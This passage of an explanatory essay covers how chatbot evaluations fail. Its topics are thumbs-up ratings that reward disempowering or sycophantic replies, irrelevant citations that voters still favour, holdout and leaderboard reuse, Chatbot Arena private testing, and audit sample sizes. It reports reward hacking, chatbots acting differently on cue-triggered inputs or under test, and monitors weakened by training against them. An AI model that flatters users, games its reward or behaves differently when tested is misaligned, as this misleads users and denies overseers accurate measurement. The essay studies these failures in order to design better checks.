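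Differences between subjects are a less likely explanation. Coding conversations might get more thumbs-down because broken code is easy to notice, which would make personal conversations look good by comparison, but Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all subjects. They do not describe a similar comparison within each month, although flagged conversations and thumbs-up ratings both became more common over the period. The thumbs-up rate averaged about 77 per cent in the first seven months and 83 per cent after that. If flagged conversations were twice as common in the later months, the timing alone would put their thumbs-up rate about 1 point above the baseline.

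The classifier makes mistakes too. The researchers tested it on 50 conversations that one person had labelled, with 350 ratings across the three categories and four related risk factors, such as the user's vulnerability. The classifier chose the same level as the person in 74 per cent of cases and came within one level in 96 per cent. Random errors of this size would mostly make the difference in ratings harder to see.

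A systematic error is more worrying. The instructions for classifying distorted beliefs include whether the user pushed back as a factor, and reserve the severe level for users who rarely did. This is reasonable for finding people who were misled, but users who argue with the chatbot are more likely to click thumbs-down, so conversations with dissatisfied users are less likely to be flagged. Some of the link between risk and approval could therefore come from the instructions.

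These problems make it impossible to say how much of the higher approval was due to the risky replies themselves. The direction of the result is more credible because it agrees with randomised experiments in which people preferred the chatbot that took their side.

### A test of a preference model

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model, which they call a preference model, would discourage disempowering replies. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

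To get prompts on which a chatbot could easily go wrong, the researchers had Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a bad reply, such as a request to confirm a conspiracy theory or a plea to be told what to do. Haiku 4.5 then answered them, instructed to validate users and give them orders, and the researchers kept 360 prompts that were especially likely to produce disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and Opus 4.5 judged whether each reply supported disempowerment.

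The researchers then used the preference model's scores for best-of-$n$ sampling. For comparison, they used two artificial selectors, one that avoided disempowering replies whenever it could and another that always chose them. These showed how far selection could lower or raise the rate of disempowering replies.

Choosing replies with the real preference model hardly changed the level of disempowerment, even though the average score of the chosen replies rises with $n$. Training for honesty and harmlessness may have kept the preference model from rewarding disempowerment as strongly as the thumbs data might suggest, but it did not teach the model to avoid disempowerment reliably.

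The preference model's choice was sometimes reasonable even when the grader had marked the reply down. In one example, a user with a report due had not eaten by one in the afternoon and asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply told the user to stop and eat immediately. The other gave much the same advice but added that the user knew their own situation best. The grader counted only the first as disempowering, but the preference model scored it 0.84 and the second −0.14. Many people in the user's position would also prefer the first reply.

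Sharma and colleagues found that their grader sometimes graded replies with identical advice differently because of a phrase such as "but you know best", and sometimes for no apparent reason. They acknowledge that users' preferences may reflect a lasting wish to defer to others. The test used one preference model and invented prompts, so it cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use, or what effect full training on the same scores would have.

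### A year of rising approval

In the rated conversations, the thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.7 per cent a year later. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential also became more common over that period, especially from about June 2025.

Most of the improvement in ratings must have come from other conversations, because those with this potential stayed below 10 per cent of the sample. Even if their share had grown from zero to 10 per cent and every one had received a thumbs-up, they would explain less than 2.5 of the 8 points. Better answers to ordinary questions could easily explain the rest.

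The growing risk is harder to explain. It coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it developed over several months, and a new model alone would probably cause a sudden jump. Personal subjects became more common, but the risk also increased within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or better models may have given them fewer coding failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any single cause. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which counts against the simplest explanation, that Claude became more flattering.

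Sharma and colleagues also checked whether subjects became more popular in months when they carried more risk. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software. These correlations are weak evidence that users seek out risky conversations, because any two quantities that drift upwards over the same 14 months will be correlated.

### Citations that do not support the answer

It is easier to check whether a cited web page supports a claim than whether advice has distorted someone's values. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from two chatbots that could search the web and cite what they found. For about 800 conversations, a language model then checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it.

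The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to estimate how each feature of an answer related to winning. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so voters favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers with supporting ones. A chatbot trained on such votes could raise its score by adding links unrelated to its claims.

As with Claude's ratings, this is only a correlation. Answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that voters liked, and the model that checked the pages could have misjudged some pages. The votes were not random, however. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, excluding ties, agreed with the user 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

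Voters in some other studies were more careful. *SciArena* (2025), a similar study of answers based on scientific literature, found that its users clearly preferred relevant citations that supported the text. They also favoured long answers less strongly than voters in the study by Miroyan and colleagues. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations overall and penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Readers can see a missing reference on the page, but they usually have to open a source to find out that it is irrelevant. People who know the subject may also be more likely to check, so the same kind of vote can be a better proxy in some settings than in others.

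Logs also contain complaints in users' follow-up messages, which, unlike clicks, can explain what was wrong. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from real conversations, *WildReward* (2026) found that about 82 per cent gave no explicit feedback and 17 per cent were negative. Some of the negative messages objected to correct refusals. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on the content of such comments as well as on whether they were positive or negative. This improved answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

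## What makes a check independent, and how it stops being so

Anyone who opens a cited page can see whether it supports an answer, however much they liked the answer. This makes the page a more independent check than a vote. A check is independent of an optimised metric to the extent that it passes four tests:

- The training reward does not include it.
- Nobody uses it to choose among versions.
- Its errors have different causes from the metric's errors.
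- The chatbot cannot distinguish the check from ordinary use.

A measure can pass some of these tests and still add little, like the length-based warning score in Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment.

A check should resemble ordinary use because a chatbot can learn to behave differently when it receives particular cues. In the experiment where 2 per cent of users were gameable, the cue was a note about the user. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a certain input triggers, though nobody had planted this one. A test without such notes would not trigger the harm. A chatbot can behave differently in tests without any concept of a test, simply because test conversations are shorter than real ones or lack the memories a real user's account would contain.

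If a company trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, the same ratings from new users pass at most two of the four tests. They come from ordinary use, and if the company has built only one candidate, it isn't using them to choose among several. They fail the other two tests because the rating is still part of the reward and new users make the same mistakes as earlier ones. The table compares these ratings with two other checks.

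| Check | Outside the reward | Unused in selection | Different errors | Resembles ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up from new users | No | Only with a single candidate | No | Yes |
| A published sycophancy test | Yes, unless training included similar questions | Depends on the company | Mostly | Often not |
| Doctors' grades for real health conversations | Yes | Yes, if they grade after the choice | Mostly | Yes |

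Doctors do not pass perfectly either, because a confident tone can sway them too.

### How reuse turns a check into a target

Suppose the company keeps a set of health questions out of training and uses them to compare candidates. If it releases the candidate with the highest score, it selects partly for luck. *The reusable holdout*, a blog post by Hardt (2015), illustrates the problem with a cartoon about testing many colours of jelly bean for a link with acne. Eventually, one colour passes the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. With twenty colours and no real link, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

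When the chatbot with the highest test score is chosen, that score tends to overstate its quality. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and the test gives each one its true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of one point. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 points, so the winner looks about 1.5 points better than it is. The overestimate would average 0.56 points with two versions and 2.25 with fifty. It is smaller if all versions answer the same questions, because they then share some of the error. Testing the winner on a new set of questions removes the overestimate, because its error on those questions averages zero.

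Selection is still worthwhile if the versions differ in true quality. If true quality also varied between versions with a standard deviation of one point, the winner of ten would on average score 2.2 points higher than a typical version and be 1.1 points better. But new questions do not help when versions differ in something the test wrongly rewards, such as flattery.

Correcting for luck is fairly simple when developers list all their candidates before they see any results, but harder when they use each result to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *The reusable holdout* (*Science*, 2015). (A holdout is data that analysts keep out of training and use to test the result.) The team generated random records with 10,000 attributes each and labelled them at random, so no rule could predict the labels better than chance.

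A simulated analyst had 10,000 of these records for training and another 10,000 as a holdout. The analyst picked the attributes most strongly related to the label in the training data, then kept those that were also related strongly enough, and in the same direction, in the holdout. The analyst combined them into a prediction rule and tested it on the same holdout. When the analyst started from 500 attributes, the rule appeared to be more than 63 per cent accurate, but its true accuracy was 50 per cent.

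The analyst had used the holdout only to confirm individual attributes, but this step favoured attributes that happened to match the labels in both sets, and hundreds of small coincidences added up. A chatbot team could make the same mistake by trying forty small changes, keeping those that improve a sycophancy score, and then reporting the combined version's score on the same test.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a program called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout. If a result is about the same in the training data and the holdout, the program returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added. In the experiment, this prevented the false discovery. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 attributes that did carry information, the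 analyst still found a good rule.

Short answers protect a holdout because they give developers little to adapt to. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, a companion paper by the same team, makes this precise. Suppose that a test has a probability $\beta$ of misleading developers about any candidate they fixed in advance. After $k$ yes-or-no answers, they could have arrived at any of at most $2^k$ candidates, depending on the answers. The probability that the test misleads them about the one they reach is therefore at most

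$$2^k \beta$$

With ten pass-or-fail results, a one-in-a-million risk grows to at most about one in a thousand. A score between 0 and 1 with five decimal places carries about as much information as 17 pass-or-fail results, so ten such scores make the bound too large to guarantee anything. Developers may not exploit all that detail, but a launch gate that reports only pass or fail should stay independent for longer than one that reports exact scores.

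Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied similar reasoning to machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. Their mechanism, also called the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. This is enough for a competitor who only wants to know whether the latest attempt was an improvement. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this attitude the leaderboard principle.

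To test the Ladder, Blum and Hardt devised an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that get at least half the answers right, and then submits the majority answer to each question. On an ordinary leaderboard based on 4,000 yes-or-no questions, the final sheet scored well above its true level, but it did no better than chance on 8,000 other questions. With $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, this attack can produce an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ on an ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder's error is at most of order $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$ under any strategy. If the number of submissions rises from 10 to 1,000, the first expression grows tenfold and the second by less than half.

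Reuse does not always do this much damage. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 submissions to a real competition on predicting photo quality, and found little overfitting. The Ladder would have ranked the leading entries almost exactly as the ordinary leaderboard did. They suggest that people who only check whether their latest version clearly beats the last already do by hand what the Ladder does.

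The simplest version of the Ladder assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts need roughly ten times as much. A company that tests many versions under different names is similar to a competitor with many accounts.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

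Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, turns its visitors' votes into a public ranking of models. Visitors can ask whatever they like, so developers have no fixed list of questions to prepare for. But a high rank attracts press coverage and influences the industry, which gives companies a reason to optimise their models for the score.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models and found that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard in the weeks before Llama 4's release. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site, so they had an interest in the result, as did the site's operators.

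The two sides disagree about how much a company can gain this way. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but describe its size inconsistently, in one place as about 100 points from 10 versions and in another as about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

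Luck alone could plausibly produce the operators' figure. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions should score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. On the site's scale, a lead of 14 points means winning about 52 per cent of votes.

LMArena also argues that any larger gain must come from a substantially better model. This follows only if "better" means that voters prefer it. A company with 27 versions might find one that gives more useful answers, or one that gives equally useful answers in a more likeable way, and fresh votes would confirm either version's lead.

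Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model to the site twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between the two results. LMArena correctly points out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that can publish the higher score and withhold the lower one still benefits from that noise. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

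Companies that test more versions also collect more of the site's conversations, which they can use for training. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data and compared each with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
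| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 difficult questions from the site, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The researchers suggest that the ArenaHard gain may be overfitting to the site. LMArena replies that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result does not show what human voters would have preferred. The flat MMLU score does not rule out a real improvement either, because practice at open-ended conversation might improve conversation without adding knowledge. The experiment does show that a model can improve greatly on the kind of question asked on the site while its score on another test barely changes.

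The questions are also less fresh than the votes. In the nearly 200,000 single-question conversations that Cohere received from the site through its own models, 7.3 per cent of the questions from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick raised a different problem in April 2025, because the model visitors had voted on was not the one Meta released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta had customised its entry for human preference and should have made this clearer. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, the entry fell from second place to fifth when the ranking adjusted for presentation style. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* gives the released version's rank as 32nd, but takes this figure from a social media post.

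heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". The votes may well have been an accurate record of what visitors liked. They still told developers who downloaded Maverick very little about the model they were getting.

The operators have since tightened their rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 2026, still lets companies test several private versions, but it marks the winner's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive after release. If a model appears on the leaderboard before its public release, the company must confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one tested. Fresh votes remove the part of the winner's score that came from luck, and the written confirmation addresses the Llama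 4 problem. Neither rule affects what voters reward, and the operators do not regard that as a fault. The Decoder quotes them as saying that if private testing helps companies optimise for people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to train with several reward models instead of one. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested such ensembles, combining the members' scores by methods such as averaging. The ensembles reduced reward hacking, and they worked better when their members had differed since the earliest stage of training. But some reward hacking remained because the members made similar errors.

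The arithmetic of averaging explains the limit. If each of $m$ reward models has error variance $\sigma^2$, and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models still leaves 68 per cent of a single model's error variance, and adding more models can't bring it below 60 per cent. If the raters prefer flattery, for example, all the models would share the resulting error.

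Expert reviewers can judge replies by standards other than whether they enjoyed them. The main evidence for this in a real release comes from the testers OpenAI overruled in April 2025. OpenAI does not say that it hid from them which version they were testing. Doing so seems sensible, because people in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the same reply higher when they thought a person had written it. But blinding does not equip reviewers to find mistakes. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment did not know which answers came from the trained model, and they still accepted many wrong ones.

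Verified answers avoid this problem where the facts are available. If an AI agent tells a customer that it has changed a booking, a program can check the database for the change. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) used such records to improve the instructions of a language model that judged agents' work from transcripts alone. On customer-service tasks, the judge passed 17.3 per cent of the failed attempts with standard instructions and 11.5 per cent with the improved ones. The difference was only three cases, and the improved judge did not agree with the records significantly more often overall.

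Even the improved judge passed some failures that checking the database would have caught. But Quinn and colleagues note that checking results in a live system can be harmful, for instance if someone issues a real refund just to grade the agent. And many questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether to leave a job, have no record to check.

Paired sycophancy probes, such as the poem test Williams and colleagues used, can cover some of those questions. A tester sends the same request twice, changing only what the user hopes to hear, so a consistent difference between the replies reveals bias even if nobody knows how good the poem is. Pairing also removes the variation between easy and hard requests, so the same number of probes gives a more precise result.

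These probes can miss behaviour they don't test, since a chatbot can be impartial about poems and still encourage someone to gamble. Probes that resemble a product's real conversations should do better, but to write them a company must already know roughly what it is looking for.

Delayed surveys catch errors that become obvious with time. Someone whose chatbot falsely confirmed a flight will rate it differently after arriving at the airport. But users in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment continued to rate the affirming chatbot highly, so a delay of that length does not expose flattery that people still enjoy. The people worst affected may also have stopped using the product and never see the survey. The case for delayed surveys rests mostly on reasoning, since none of the experiments described here tested whether one would have caught a known fault.

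### How many conversations to read

Even an excellent reviewer can miss a fault that affects few conversations. If 2 per cent of conversations are affected, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

An audit of this size would therefore find no affected conversations 13 per cent of the time. If reviewers recognise only half of the affected conversations, the chance of finding none rises to 37 per cent. With perfect reviewers, the audit would need 149 conversations to bring that chance below 5 per cent, and 228 to bring it below 1 per cent.

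To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case of a rare fault, an audit must cover a number of conversations equal to about three divided by the fault's rate. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 of the Claude conversations they analysed, so an audit would have to cover about 3,900 conversations to have that chance of finding a case.

Finding an example of a fault is also much easier than showing that a new version is worse. Suppose a fault affects 1 per cent of conversations with the old version and 2 per cent with the new one. Reviewers would need to read about 2,300 conversations from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. It would be impractical for a company to ask doctors to read that many for every small update.

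Auditors can read fewer conversations if they sample more heavily from risky subjects. About 8 per cent of the Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, so a random sample of 100 of them would almost certainly include some. But a company that reads only conversations on risky subjects will not find faults in subjects it considers safe, so part of the sample should be drawn at random from all subjects. The sampled conversations should include any memories the chatbot had about the user, because these might trigger the fault.

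### Whether a good check should join the reward

A company with a measure that detects bad advice could prevent much of the harm by adding the measure to the training reward, instead of using it only after training. OpenAI did this with its sycophancy score for GPT-5, and its figures from live traffic suggest that users received far fewer sycophantic replies as a result.

The objection is strong, because the purpose of measurement is to improve the product. But when a company optimises a chatbot for a measurement, it loses some of its ability to tell whether the improvement was real. Training a chatbot against a monitor can also weaken that monitor.

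A falling score on a used-up check is still a warning, as the fall in the helpfulness score was in Meta's experiment with heart reactions. The company needs another measure to interpret a rising score, and it can get that measure in several ways.

The company could write a fresh test for every release. Dwork and colleagues describe collecting new data as the only safe approach known before their own, and say that analysts often avoid it because it costs so much. The company could also rotate several tests, so that each is used less often, or keep one audit in reserve for its most important releases.

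To compare the costs, suppose the company releases 12 updates a year, two of them major, and each test has 500 cases. Writing a case costs $40, and having an expert grade the chatbot's reply costs $10.

| Approach | Cases written | Replies graded | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh test for every release | 6,000 | 6,000 | $300,000 |
| Four tests in rotation | 2,000 | 6,000 | $140,000 |
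| A new reserved audit for each major release | 1,000 | 1,000 | $50,000 |

Rotation costs less than half as much as fresh tests, but it uses each set of cases for three releases, so developers gradually adapt to it. The reserved audit is cheapest but gives no information about the ten minor updates. A reasonable compromise is to rotate tests for minor updates and reserve a new audit for major ones. Retired cases can go into training, which gives the company much of the benefit of adding the check to the reward.

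If an audit uses new questions but keeps the grader from training, it will still miss the faults that grader misses, so the company should change the grader as well as the questions.

The company must decide in advance what happens after a failed audit. Suppose a faulty version has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the company keeps making trivial changes and resubmitting it, the chance that it passes within five attempts is 41 per cent. Resubmitting until a version passes turns the audit into a target, even if no one added it to the reward.

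### A plan for one chatbot

The imaginary company with the thumbs-up buttons could apply this by using separate measures for training, selection and audit. Suppose its chatbot answers general questions and makes bookings, and many users also ask about their health and relationships.

| Job | Measures | When the company uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A reward model based on thumbs-up ratings, with a low weight; answers and bookings that a program can verify; sycophancy probes about creative work and business plans | Throughout training |
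| Selection | 1,600 new questions with known answers; blind comparisons by paid raters who did not write the prompts | Once for each candidate |
| Audit | Blind expert grades of real conversations; sycophancy probes about health and relationships | Once, after choosing the winner |
| Follow-up | A survey two weeks after a booking or practical advice | After release |

The training and audit probes are chosen to cover different subjects. If the company trains the chatbot not to flatter novelists and the chatbot also stops flattering people about their marriages, the training has probably generalised.

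Suppose the company builds ten candidates, each of which answers about 80 per cent of the selection questions correctly, with a standard error of one percentage point. The winner scores 2.5 points above the average candidate, but up to about 1.5 of those points could be luck, so the company tests the winner on a second set of questions and reports only that result. Raters must also like the winner at least as much as the current version. The company does not use thumbs-up ratings to make the choice.

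The company then stops changing the winning version and gives it to 1 per cent of users for a week. It investigates if the thumbs-up rate falls, but does not count a rise in the new version's favour.

For the audit, it takes 230 random conversations from the trial and another 100 about health and relationships, all from users who have agreed to this. It mixes them with the same number from the old version and hides which version each came from. The experts can look up facts, have no fixed time limit, and mark any reply that would leave the user seriously misinformed or encourage them to do something harmful. If 2 per cent of the new version's conversations contain such a reply and the experts recognise them all, the chance that they find none in the random sample is less than 1 per cent.

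Suppose that the thumbs-up rate rises by four points, and that the experts find serious faults in five of 230 random conversations from the new version and one of 230 from the old. If the two versions were equally good, six faulty conversations would split at least this unevenly about one time in five. This evidence is too weak to show that the new version is worse, but it is also a poor basis for releasing it. The company should extend the trial and have the experts grade about 2,300 random conversations from each version, which would cost $46,000 at $10 per conversation. If the difference is real, the company can use the faulty conversations for training, but it will need to audit the next candidate on new conversations.
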